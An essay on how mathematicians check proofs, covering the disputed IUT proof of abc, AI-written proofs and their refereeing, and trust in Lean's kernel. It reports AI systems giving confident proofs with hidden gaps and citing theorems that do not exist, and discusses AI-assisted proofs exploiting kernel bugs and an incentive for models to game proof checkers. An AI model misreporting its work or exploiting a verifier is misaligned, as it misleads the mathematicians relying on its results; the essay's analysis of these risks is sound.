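The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers *a* and *b* with no common factor, and their sum *c*. Let *d* be the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. For 3 + 125 = 128, these primes are 2, 3 and 5, so *d* is 30, much smaller than *c*. The conjecture is that such cases are rare. More exactly, for every ε > 0, only finitely many triples (*a*, *b*, *c*) have *c* > *d*^(1+ε) (O'Neil, 2012, *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*).

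In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences (RIMS) in Kyoto, posted four papers on what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT, which he said proved the abc conjecture. Scientific American's *Proof Claimed for Deep Connection between Prime Numbers* reported early on that very few other mathematicians fully understood the techniques. *The New York Times*, *Nature* and *Science* also covered the claim, but six months later mathematicians had still not accepted the 500-page proof, according to Science News' *A theorem in limbo shows that QED is not the last word*. O'Neil argued that it was Mochizuki's job to convince other mathematicians, not their job to try to understand him. Specialists tried to understand the proof at a workshop in Oxford in December 2015, which Mochizuki joined by video, but Scientific American's *Biggest Mystery in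 Mathematics in Limbo after Cryptic Meeting* reported no firm answers.

*On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) gives a simplified picture of the strategy. Take two copies of a number system and match each number *x* in one copy with *x^N* in the other. The matching preserves multiplication but not addition. On a logarithmic scale it multiplies sizes by *N*, because log *x^N* = *N* log *x*. Mochizuki claims that one can nevertheless describe both copies inside a common container, in which a size *h*, measuring the complexity of a curve built from *a*, *b* and *c*, changes only by a small error. Very roughly, if *Nh* and *h* differ by at most *C*, then *h* cannot exceed *C*/(*N* − 1). A bound of this kind would imply the conjecture.

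The proof depends on whether the two sizes can be compared in this way. Mochizuki makes the comparison in the third paper, in the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German specialists in arithmetic geometry, went to Kyoto to discuss this step with him and came back convinced that it fails. On their reading, the various copies of the real numbers do not match up consistently if one keeps track of how they correspond. Repairing the mismatch takes a correction so large that the final inequality is no longer useful. Mochizuki replied that they had simplified his theory so much that it was no longer the same theory.

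James Douglas Boyd, who interviewed Mochizuki at length, came to share Scholze and Stix's concern. In a comment on *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* (2025), a blog post by the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit, Boyd compares using the theory's separate "universes" to typing the two sides of a faulty equation into two different computers, so that neither gives an error message. In this analogy, Scholze and Stix typed the whole equation into one computer.

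Mochizuki's supporters say they have studied the proof and that it is correct. Woit's *ABC is Still a Conjecture* describes them as a small circle based in Kyoto and Nottingham, and his later *A Report From Mochizuki* says virtually all other experts disagree with them. Woit is a blunt critic of the proof, but Kiran Kedlaya, a number theorist who had spent years trying to verify it, gave a similar account in Scientific American's *Mathematical Proof That Rocked Number Theory Will Be Published*, saying that opinion had not changed much since 2018.

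Kedlaya was responding to a journal's acceptance of the proof. The papers appeared in 2021 in *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences*, which is run by Mochizuki's own institute and had him as chief editor. He took no part in the decision, and the referees may have been careful and fair, but publication changed few minds. A journal's approval helps outsiders only because they assume that competent people with no stake in the result have read the paper. Here they could not see who had read it, and they knew that the author edited the journal and that Scholze and Stix's objection was unresolved.

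Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, calls Mochizuki's proof incomplete, but also rejects Scholze and Stix's argument and offers his own work as a sound version of IUT. Woit reports that Mochizuki and Scholze both disagree with Joshi.

### Two attempts at formalisation

By 2026 two groups, one of them Mochizuki's own, were trying to formalize IUT in Lean. *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025) has a section on Lean, and Mochizuki's progress report of April 2026 sets out five stages, beginning with the disputed step. His group was then early in the first stage. Mochizuki values Lean mainly as a way to communicate, since he considers the logic of the theory rather simple and thinks a machine-checked record would protect it from misinterpretation. He says his group's code already captures the logic of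 the final portion but is too skeletal to release.

Lean can confirm that one statement follows from another without a proof of the first. Mochizuki has split the disputed step by introducing an intermediate result, "Theorem 3.11.5", which does not appear in the original papers. The skeletal code covers the derivation of Corollary 3.12 from that theorem. If the difficulty lies in the earlier part, the derivation of Theorem 3.11.5 itself, Lean could accept every line of the code without checking it. Mochizuki reports substantial progress on that part as well.

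The other group is Project LANA, which ZEN University, an online university in Japan, made public on 31 March 2026 after two and a half years of work. Its leader, Fumiharu Kato, had earlier written a popular book about IUT. ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA for Computer-Assisted Verification* (2026) lists four other core members: Kedlaya, Johan Commelin, Adam Topaz and Yuichiro Hoshi. Commelin and Topaz had led the Lean verification of a difficult theorem of Scholze's, a task Scholze had proposed as a challenge. Hoshi works at RIMS, and Mochizuki names a Y. Hoshi among the collaborators on his own formalisation.

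LANA describes itself as neutral, though one of its members, Hoshi, comes from Mochizuki's circle. Because so few people know the theory, a panel without anyone from that circle could have been accused of not understanding it. Hoshi's membership makes the panel less independent, but it also makes it harder to attribute the panel's failure to be convinced to hostility or lack of access.

ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), which summarises an interim report of 17 July, says that the step to Corollary 3.12 remains unclear to many members. For instance, they could not see why two calculations are equivalent, which Mochizuki treats as trivial. The project suspended judgement on whether the gap is in the proof or in its members' understanding.

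Others summarised the report differently. Woit (2026), in *Various and Sundry*, concluded that LANA had found a precise gap exactly where Scholze and Stix had placed it, and that the journal's refereeing had failed. One commenter on Woit's post wrote that the group had found the proof "unformalizable". Another, Wolfgang Keller, quoted passages in which LANA disagrees with Scholze and Stix. LANA agrees that their diagram is inconsistent, but does not think that Mochizuki's strategy relies on it. In LANA's version, the proof needs a different compatibility condition, which is "not manifestly false" but which the team cannot prove. Woit answered that this leaves the proof where it was in 2018. He is right as far as whether anyone has proved abc, since an unproved condition is a gap whichever diagram is used. The disagreement over the diagram matters more to someone deciding whether the theory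 could be repaired.

### Why a formal proof could not settle the third case

Gonthier ended the doubts about the four colour theorem 29 years after the original proof was announced, and Hales's team ended those about the Kepler conjecture after 16 years. In both cases, people worried that a mistake might lie in a mass of detail too large for anyone to get through, and computers are good at getting through detail. The experts' provisional confidence was justified both times. That is mildly reassuring about expert confidence in general, though Kempe's contemporaries were also confident in his proof of the four colour theorem, which was flawed.

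The trouble with Mochizuki's claimed proof of abc is a single step that most specialists who have examined it cannot follow, and a person who cannot follow a step cannot write it in Lean. In a comment on Woit's 2025 post, the mathematician Timothy Chow explained why a proof assistant is of little use against a claimant who will not concede. A complete formal proof of abc would settle the main controversy, but if the attempt fails, the claimant can always blame the people who tried. Short of a formal disproof of the conjecture, which Chow thinks nobody expects, no computation can show that a text cannot be turned into a proof. Chow also saw no sign that anyone on Mochizuki's side thought formalisation worthwhile. That has since changed, but his point about failed attempts still holds.

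Usually the author settles the matter. Another commenter on the same post, DL, claims to have pointed out eight to ten serious errors in other people's papers over ten years. Typically the authors resisted for a couple of days, spent a couple of months trying to fix the gap, and then withdrew the claim. Outsiders seldom hear about such cases and don't need to, because the two sides eventually agree.

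More labour might not help either. Flyspeck took a large team more than a decade, but Bailey reports that Anthropic's Claude had completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by September 2026. Mochizuki suggests that machines might formalise the uncontroversial background to IUT, while his own group will probably have to write the code for the disputed part. Somebody may prove abc by another route, perhaps with AI, but that would not show whether Mochizuki had proved it in 2012.

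An outsider can only weigh one group of experts against another. A small group that has understood something difficult looks much like one that has talked itself into a mistake, which is the problem with Nguyen's cognitive islands. LANA's report helps a little. Capable people, including a RIMS colleague of Mochizuki's, spent more than a year on the logic in contact with him and still could not see why the crucial step works. That is surprising if the logic is as simple as he says, and it counts against the proof without refuting it. Better evidence will be hard to get from people who have not already taken a side. Woit used to check his opinions on the dispute with specialists before publishing them. He stopped largely because they told him it was a waste of time and that they would no longer engage with it.

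## Specialists reading AI-written proofs

The specialists who gave up on the abc dispute were arguing about a single proof. AI systems now write proofs faster than specialists can read them, and there is often no human author who could explain a difficult step.

A specialist who reviews an AI-written proof searches the literature for earlier proofs of the result and checks whether the papers the AI system cites contain what it attributes to them. She reads the steps, and if the argument holds, she or somebody else usually rewrites it, because the AI's version tends to be long and badly organised. She also judges whether the result matters. Journal referees do most of this for human papers, but they can usually assume that the author understood the argument and would be embarrassed by a false one.

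### The unit distance disproof

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He got about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs from a square grid, where the term added to 1 in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. He believed that no arrangement could do much better, and most experts agreed. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+ε) pairs, for some fixed ε greater than zero.

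Nine outside mathematicians explain how this works in a companion paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Erdős's construction and the model's both use a large set of points and a collection of moves of length one, chosen so that a move from one point in the set usually ends at another. The number of unit distances is then roughly half the number of points times the number of moves. Erdős took his points from the whole-number grid, which number theorists treat as a number system, and gained moves by using more and more primes. The model kept the primes fixed and used an infinite sequence of number systems of increasing degree. At degree 2*f* there are at most *B*^*f* points and at least *A*^*f*/2 unit distances, for constants *A* > *B* > 1. However large *f* becomes, the exponent therefore stays at about log *A*/log *B* or higher,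 which is more than 1. With the constants that Alon and colleagues chose, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. This is too small to make a visible difference in any set of points a person could draw, but it is enough to disprove the conjecture.

According to Computational Complexity's *OpenAI Produces a Counterexample to the Erdos Conjecture* (2026), Lijie Chen of OpenAI ran the model, and two colleagues, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, checked the proof. They then asked Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto to check it because he knew the number theory behind the sequence of systems. Litt wrote that it did not take him long to convince himself.

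OpenAI correctly announced that external mathematicians had checked the proof, but the nine who wrote the companion paper had different roles. Litt had little experience with the unit distance problem, and Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood, both number theorists, had never come across it. Noga Alon had heard Erdős lecture on it many times. Timothy Gowers wrote that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the disproof in detail. Together they could judge both the argument and its importance, but an outsider who counts nine names as nine independent readings will overestimate the evidence.

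The rewriting was probably the most useful check. The model had used many different primes, once each, and had to balance their number against another quantity that tends to grow with it. After reading the proof, Will Sawin noticed that a single prime, used many times, would be enough. The nine then gave a complete argument in a few pages, and an error in the steps they replaced would no longer affect the theorem. Victor Wang thought the checking had gone smoothly because the argument was short, and that people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer one.

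Their literature search found several ideas closely related to the model's, which Wood says OpenAI's paper did not properly reference. They were enthusiastic about the result's importance, with reservations. Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website of Erdős problems, asked whether it had taught anyone something new about discrete geometry and answered with a "moderated yes". According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, several of the experts OpenAI consulted thought a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been much richer than a counterexample.

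Wood also warned that a single success does not show how often AI systems' claimed proofs have been wrong. She expects it will often be easier for an AI system to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one, and she thinks mathematicians are not ready for this.

### How often plausible proofs fail

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, has tried to measure this. Its organisers collect problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, so AI systems cannot look up the answers. In February 2026 they posted ten problems and gave everyone a week to solve them. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that AI systems solved at least six, but that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet. It was also hard to tell how much human help the systems had received.

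*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, which the organisers ran themselves. Each of the ten problems had a human proof of at most eight pages. The organisers gave the problems to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three *harnesses*, which are programs that call an AI model many times and make it check its own work. These systems produced 39 solutions. Thirty referees, chosen for their knowledge of the particular problems, met at Harvard for two days in June. Two or three of them read each solution without knowing which system had written it.

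The referees gave each solution one of four ratings: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, or rejection. They considered an error minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without anyone checking the correction. Bad writing and missing citations could not lower a correct solution's rating below "minor revisions".

| System | Flawless or minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Running cost |
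|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |
| Total | 17 | 3 | 19 | $9,116 |

Twenty-two of the 39 solutions failed. Technical faults corrupted some of Momus's run, and excluding Momus, 13 of 29 failed. Not all of the failed proofs were convincing, since in at least five of the 22 the system admitted that its proof was incomplete.

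Other flawed proofs would have fooled most readers. For a problem about random heat flow, ChatGPT gave a purportedly complete proof that cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only *almost* everywhere, meaning that exceptions can exist on a set of probability zero. Those exceptions were the whole difficulty of the problem. The organisers thought that a non-expert would struggle to find the error. On another problem, ChatGPT deduced the answer in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem.

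Abouzaid and colleagues report that in these failures the systems tended to handle routine steps in meticulous detail and pass over the hardest ones, sometimes with a reference to "standard arguments". A reader who samples steps at random will therefore overestimate such a proof. Checking correctness also involved checking citations. Citations mattered for credit too, since several correct solutions to one problem closely followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz, down to his labels, and two of them did not cite it.

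The failure rate has fallen since. First Proof (2026) announced on 14 October that the best system in a third round had solved nine of ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, called directly, seven. Every submission from a system built on Kimi K3, which anyone can download and run, contained major errors. This time the organisers deducted marks for wrong answers to encourage systems to leave problems blank, and First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows that Anthropic's entry, Siege, did so for some. The organisers judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

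These rates affect how far one favourable report can be trusted. Suppose again that a reader endorses 95 per cent of correct proofs and 20 per cent of wrong ones. In the June mixture of solutions, about 21 per cent of the endorsed proofs would be wrong. With GPT-6 Astra's October results, about 8 per cent would be wrong, if all three of its failures were wrong answers. Neither figure applies directly to famous open problems. First Proof uses problems that people have already solved in a few pages, and for the June round the organisers kept only problems that earlier models had failed in preliminary tests.

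Grading is expensive compared with generation. Thirty referees working two eight-hour days put in 480 hours, or about 12 hours for each June solution. ChatGPT produced its solutions for about $12 each, and by October GPT-6 Astra was producing solutions for less than $4 each. The referees had unusually good conditions. The solutions were at most 12 pages long, the organisers had a human proof of every result, and the people who wrote the problems had suggested who should read the solutions.

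### The October release

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 cover 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, as of 10 October, the company claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of those problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. The claimed full solutions number about 234, or one for every 17 of the roughly 4,000 problems attempted.

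On the same date, 42 per cent of the results had a complete proof in Lean, though nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. That is about 156 if the percentage refers to the 372 problems. Kevin Buzzard's figure of 290 theorems with Lean code is higher, perhaps because one problem can involve several theorems, or because the count has grown. OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add formal proofs as it obtained them.

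OpenAI's corrections as of 10 October were three withdrawals and fourteen repairs. Leech and colleagues consider the repairs normal for research mathematics but are more critical of what OpenAI left out. The company disclosed its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. For the others, a reader cannot tell how much guidance the model had or what it tried first. A specialist can check a proof without this information, but an outsider needs it to estimate how reliable the model is on its own.

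One of the most striking results was a 199-page paper in which the model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. By 10 October someone outside OpenAI had repeated the Lean check. The Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November, places all the nontrivial zeros at real part 1/2, so it implies the October result for the zeta function. It does not confirm the rest of the paper, which makes the same claim about a wider family of functions.

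Other results in the release depend on each other. One 62-page paper written by the model presents an argument that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof uses two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed by 10 October, so a referee could find no error in the paper and still not know whether the theorem is true.

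### How long the reading would take

Suppose each of the 722 manuscripts takes 40 hours of expert time, and 200 qualified readers can each spare five hours a week. Reading them all would take 28,880 hours, or about 29 weeks at 1,000 hours a week. The 40 hours are a guess; First Proof's figure of 12 hours is closer to a measurement, but it is for short proofs in better conditions.

| Assumptions | Expert hours | Weeks |
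|---|---|---|
| 722 manuscripts, 40 hours each | 28,880 | 29 |
| One manuscript for each of the 372 problems | 14,880 | 15 |
| 722 manuscripts, 12 hours each | 8,664 | 9 |
| 722 manuscripts, two independent readers at 40 hours | 57,760 | 58 |

None of these totals looks hopeless, but readers are not interchangeable across fields. If one field receives 40 manuscripts and has 50 willing readers, they will finish in less than seven weeks. A neighbouring field with 20 manuscripts and four readers will need 40 weeks, and the first field's 50 readers cannot do much to help. The total in the table is therefore a minimum, which mathematicians would reach only if every field had readers in proportion to its manuscripts.

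Litt makes a related point about his own area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, which has so few practitioners that a lack of attention arguably limits progress on every problem in it. Proofs that combine fields are even harder to find readers for, because they need specialists from each field, as the unit distance disproof did. When a paper depends on another from a different field, specialists in that field have to finish checking the second paper before readers of the first can be sure of its result.

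The estimate also assumes that no more results arrive in those 29 weeks. According to OpenAI, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking time in ChatGPT Pro, so the company could easily produce another batch before anyone had read the first.

### Attempts to relieve the shortage

The bluntest response has been to limit submissions. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the server where mathematicians post papers before journals referee them, restricted each submitter to two papers a month. arXiv called the cap a stopgap in its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. Times Higher Education reported that they rose again in October, to 42,152. The cap gives some relief to arXiv's moderators, who screen papers without refereeing them, but it does not increase the number of readers.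 The cap also did not affect OpenAI's release, because the company had put its papers on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

Marco Trombetti, a mathematician in Naples, wants to attract more readers to AI-written proofs. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) describes a public site of that name where anyone can post an AI-generated proof and others can point out gaps, simplify the argument, note that the result is already known or certify that the proof seems correct. The site would record who did what, so that checking becomes a visible contribution. Trombetti has posted AI-written solutions to problems in group theory without checking every detail himself, partly to see what happens.

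Open checking suits results that many people care about and can follow. It is less likely to help with a technical lemma that only a few people understand, since they are probably busy. Public approvals also make later readers less independent, though the site could reduce this by hiding earlier verdicts from each new reader until they have given their own.

Checking and rewriting somebody else's proof does little for a young mathematician's career, because departments hire and promote mainly for new theorems. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry discussed these incentives at Harvard on 22 and 23 October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) urges departments to stop placing most value on the first proof of a result, especially where an AI system can produce the argument with little work. It also recommends credit for turning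 a verified AI proof into readable mathematics. This seems the most promising of the three responses because it would give people a reason to check and rewrite proofs, work that is in short supply. However, hiring committees change slowly, and the manuscripts are already arriving.

The participants also want authors to understand their papers in detail and take responsibility for the claims, regardless of what a computer has checked. It is hard to see how this applies to a paper like OpenAI's on unit distances, which lists only the company as its author, according to Computational Complexity. OpenAI took advice from an independent group of mathematicians for its October release and has promised to fund workshops on major AI results. Workshops would help, although the company producing the results would be paying for specialists to read them.

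### Whether results can come before understanding

Some mathematicians think a shortage of readers is only part of the problem. On 11 September 2026, about a week after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medalists published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. A week later, the declaration had more than 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

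The signatories hold that the main goal of mathematics is conceptual understanding and that solving problems is a means to it. They complain that AI companies rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work. The Korean news report *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026) also relays their warning that producing true and false statements ever faster may destroy the soil in which new ideas grow. *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (Pachter, 2026) agrees about the companies but doubts that mathematicians live up to the same ideal, since they have taken little care of their students or of new ideas. Pachter also finds it ironic that the signatories had no time to consult more widely about a letter that complains of haste.

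Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts that the objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen expects that groups of mathematicians will interpret AI proofs after they are written, as they already do with difficult human proofs.

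There is a good case for having correct results before anyone can explain them. Many theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a reliable proof of it would make them all unconditional at once. A counterexample can save people years of trying to prove something false. OpenAI would have helped no one by keeping its disproof of the unit distance conjecture secret until there was a textbook explanation.

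That case assumes that the results are correct, however, and when no machine has checked a proof, people find out whether it is correct largely by understanding it. The nine mathematicians became confident in the unit distance disproof while working out why it succeeded. One First Proof referee approved a solution but complained that its arguments were so tangled and unmotivated that checking it line by line was quite difficult. For results like these, careful exposition is part of the evidence, and a rushed announcement leaves readers to work out the explanation themselves. But for the 42 per cent with Lean proofs, the signatories' complaint is mainly about what mathematics is for, and one can share it without doubting the theorems.

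Their worry about the soil also applies to the future supply of readers. People learn to read research proofs by spending years on problems they cannot immediately solve. Hyunwoo Kwon, a doctoral student at Brown University, told 정 that beginners now face a very strong temptation at the stage when they most need to struggle. If fewer of them get through that stage, a field with four qualified readers today may have two for the next generation of proofs.

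## What a proof checker settles and what people must still confirm

When an AI system writes its proof in Lean, a program checks the steps, so nobody has to follow them. The program thus takes over the slowest part of a referee's work. People still have to confirm that the theorem stated in the code is the one they care about and that the program works properly. The people who can confirm these things often know little about the theorem's subject.

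### From a claim to a checked proof

Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes is an informal claim. Before a computer can check a proof of it, somebody has to turn it into a *formal statement*, such as this one in Lean:

`∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, N < p ∧ p.Prime`

In words, for every natural number *N* there is a prime *p* larger than *N*. The author then writes a *proof script*, a list of instructions such as "take the smallest prime factor of *N*! + 1", where *N*! is the product of the numbers from 1 to *N*. The elaborator, a large and complicated part of Lean, carries out the instructions and produces a *proof term*, which records every logical step.

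Lean's *kernel*, the small part of the system that decides whether to accept a proof, then goes through the term. In Lean's logic, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If the term applies such a function to prove B, the kernel checks that the function received a proof of A. Most of its work is comparisons like this, with some calculation in between. The kernel checks only the finished term, regardless of any mistakes in the elaborator and whether the script came from a student, a crank or a language model.

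Lean can also write the term, with every definition it depends on, to a file of plain data. Opening this *exported proof* cannot run a program hidden in the author's code, and anyone can write a checker that reads it. The *de Bruijn criterion*, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, requires that a small independent program be able to check a system's proofs.

The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a machine-checked result to be reliable. For a Lean proof, it includes the kernel, the compiler that built it, the computer it runs on, Lean's logic, and the formal statement with all its definitions. It does not include the AI system that found the proof.

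A careless or dishonest author can enlarge the trusted base. Lean proofs may rest on *axioms*, which the kernel accepts without proof. Three are standard in ordinary mathematics, and a simple command lists the ones behind any theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, shows why the list is worth reading. The company's researchers found a text-extraction function whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition. For a piece at an extremely distant position, the definition gave an empty text and the compiled program gave the whole text. Lean lets a proof use compiled programs to speed up calculations, so both answers became theorems. They contradict each other, and any statement follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel had worked correctly, but the proof had added the compiler to the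 trusted base, which appeared as a fourth axiom in the list.

Lean's logic has to be free of contradictions too. Logicians had already shown that it is as safe as ZFC, the usual set theory, plus the assumption that infinitely many sets of a certain enormous size exist. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) proved that the two systems also have exactly the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The Riemann hypothesis can be written as a statement of that kind, so someone who accepts this extended set theory has no separate reason to distrust Lean's logic on the hypothesis.

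### Statements that are easier than they look

A *faithful statement* is a formal statement that means what the informal claim means. The kernel cannot judge faithfulness, and small mistakes can matter a great deal. The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. A hurried author might write:

`∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ, N < p ∧ N < q ∧ p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ q ∧ q - p ≤ 2`

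This appears to mean that above any number *N* there are two different primes at most two apart. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so it defines *q* − *p* as 0 whenever *q* is smaller than *p*. For *N* = 100, *q* = 113 and *p* = 127 satisfy the statement even though they are 14 apart, because Lean calculates 113 − 127 as 0. Any two different primes above *N* work if the larger one is *p*, so a student could prove the statement from Euclid's theorem. Adding the condition *p* < *q* restores the conjecture.

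An impossible hypothesis has the same effect. A theorem about every function that repeats with period 1 and is strictly increasing is true whatever its conclusion, because no such function exists. The kernel would correctly accept a proof of it, and so would any independent checker.

In his post on Xena, Buzzard gives an example of the opposite mistake. He writes Fermat's Last Theorem without requiring the numbers to be positive, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. His statement compiles, but no proof of it will. Anyone who tries to prove it should therefore find out that something is wrong, which wouldn't happen if the mistake had made the statement too easy to prove.

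The difference matters for long statements. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Buzzard says the relevant definitions are in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and that he had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. This is good evidence against one kind of error. If the code described one of the groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But if a definition let in too many groups, the theorem would be weaker than the intended one but could still be proved.

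Writing a faithful statement can itself be a research task. When Commelin's team formalised Scholze's theorem, expert mathematicians needed a month just to translate the statement of the main intermediate result, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). A draft statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a quantum complexity theory project in which AI agents wrote all the Lean code. The human supervisors and an author of the original paper then audited the main statement and its definitions down to Lean's primitives. This division of labour seems right, but it requires an author willing to help with the audit.

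Existing counts give only a rough idea of how often AI-written Lean code states something other than the intended result. In 38 of OpenAI's 290 theorems (13 per cent), the code did not state the paper's main result. One of these papers contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is a corollary from the same paper. A reader who compared the code with the paper would notice this. A wrong definition deep in a library is a different fault and harder to spot, so the 13 per cent figure is weak evidence of how common wrong definitions are.

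On a much smaller scale, the website Artificial Wasteland audited 26 Lean files behind its own pages. All six kernels accepted the files, but the site's *The Footprint Moved* lists thirteen statements on the pages that claimed more than the files proved. One site's audit of itself cannot show how common such overstatements are in general.

Even when the Lean statement matches the paper's theorem, the Lean proof may differ from the paper's proof. According to Torres's summary, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, shows that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The theorem can be true and verified even if the paper's argument for it has a gap.

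### When the checker is wrong

The kernel is small, but like any program it can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of *False*, Lean's name for a contradiction.

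Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained the cause a few days later in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). Lean users define new kinds of object by listing the ways to build them, and a definition can refer to itself through another one, as when a tree consists of a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates such nested definitions into a simpler form. In some cases, the translation dropped part of the definition, so the kernel never checked that part and an author could hide nonsense there. The elaborator would reject such a definition in ordinary Lean code, but Kumar's code passed it straight to the kernel. The developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

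Kumar's proof had also passed nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. The version of nanoda used did not have the kernel's bug but had an unrelated one, which its maintainer had fixed a week before the kernel bug became known. The proof's invalid content was in a place the kernel did not check and in a form that the old version of nanoda accepted. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

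These bugs also affected *comparator*, Lean's recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources. Comparator takes a trusted file that contains only the statement, confirms that the submitted code proves exactly that statement using only permitted axioms, and has a kernel recheck the proof. The developers acknowledge in the release note for the repaired version, Lean (2026), that a proof's author could exploit the bug even against comparator. They urge anyone who must handle malicious proofs to update nanoda as well, since one proof can exploit separate bugs in two checkers. An earlier bug, which Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol, was less serious. According to Lean's note of 22 July, an attacker could exploit it only if the malicious code ran in the same process as the kernel, and comparator runs them in separate processes.

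Other proof assistants have had such bugs, including Rocq and Isabelle. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, thinks Lean and Rocq make them more likely by putting too much in the kernel. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), he contrasts them with systems such as HOL Light, whose kernel contains a few basic rules. HOL Light's users derive recursive definitions from those rules outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot produce a contradiction. He also doubts that storing proofs is worthwhile, and knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted.

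Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used a specialised AI system to search the Lean kernel for further mistakes, and that nanoda had caught all of them. These cases are close to counterexamples, but they were deliberate tests, so Paulson may still be right that no independent checker has ever caught a false theorem that someone believed. His argument for small kernels does not depend on that claim, and it fits what went wrong in July.

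Separate kernels help most against accidents, because unrelated programs seldom have the same bug. A producer looking for exploits can get round them by testing each candidate proof against every public checker and releasing only one that they all accept. Shared code also reduces the protection. For example, the checker lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had carried over that part of the design.

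Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a Lean bug without being asked. But an AI developer that rewards a model for every proof Lean accepts would still give it an incentive to learn to exploit such bugs, which models are now good at finding. Lean's September release fixed three kernel bugs that AI testing had found.

Breitner's own answer was con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it works. Under his supervision, Claude wrote the checker and proved that every collection of theorems it accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one. The compiler that turned con-leche into a working program could still be faulty. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Breitner therefore also used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and proved that the translation,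 called con-ron, follows the original method. Both checkers came with Lean by mid-October, five weeks before anyone needed them for the Riemann hypothesis.

### Certifying the Riemann proof

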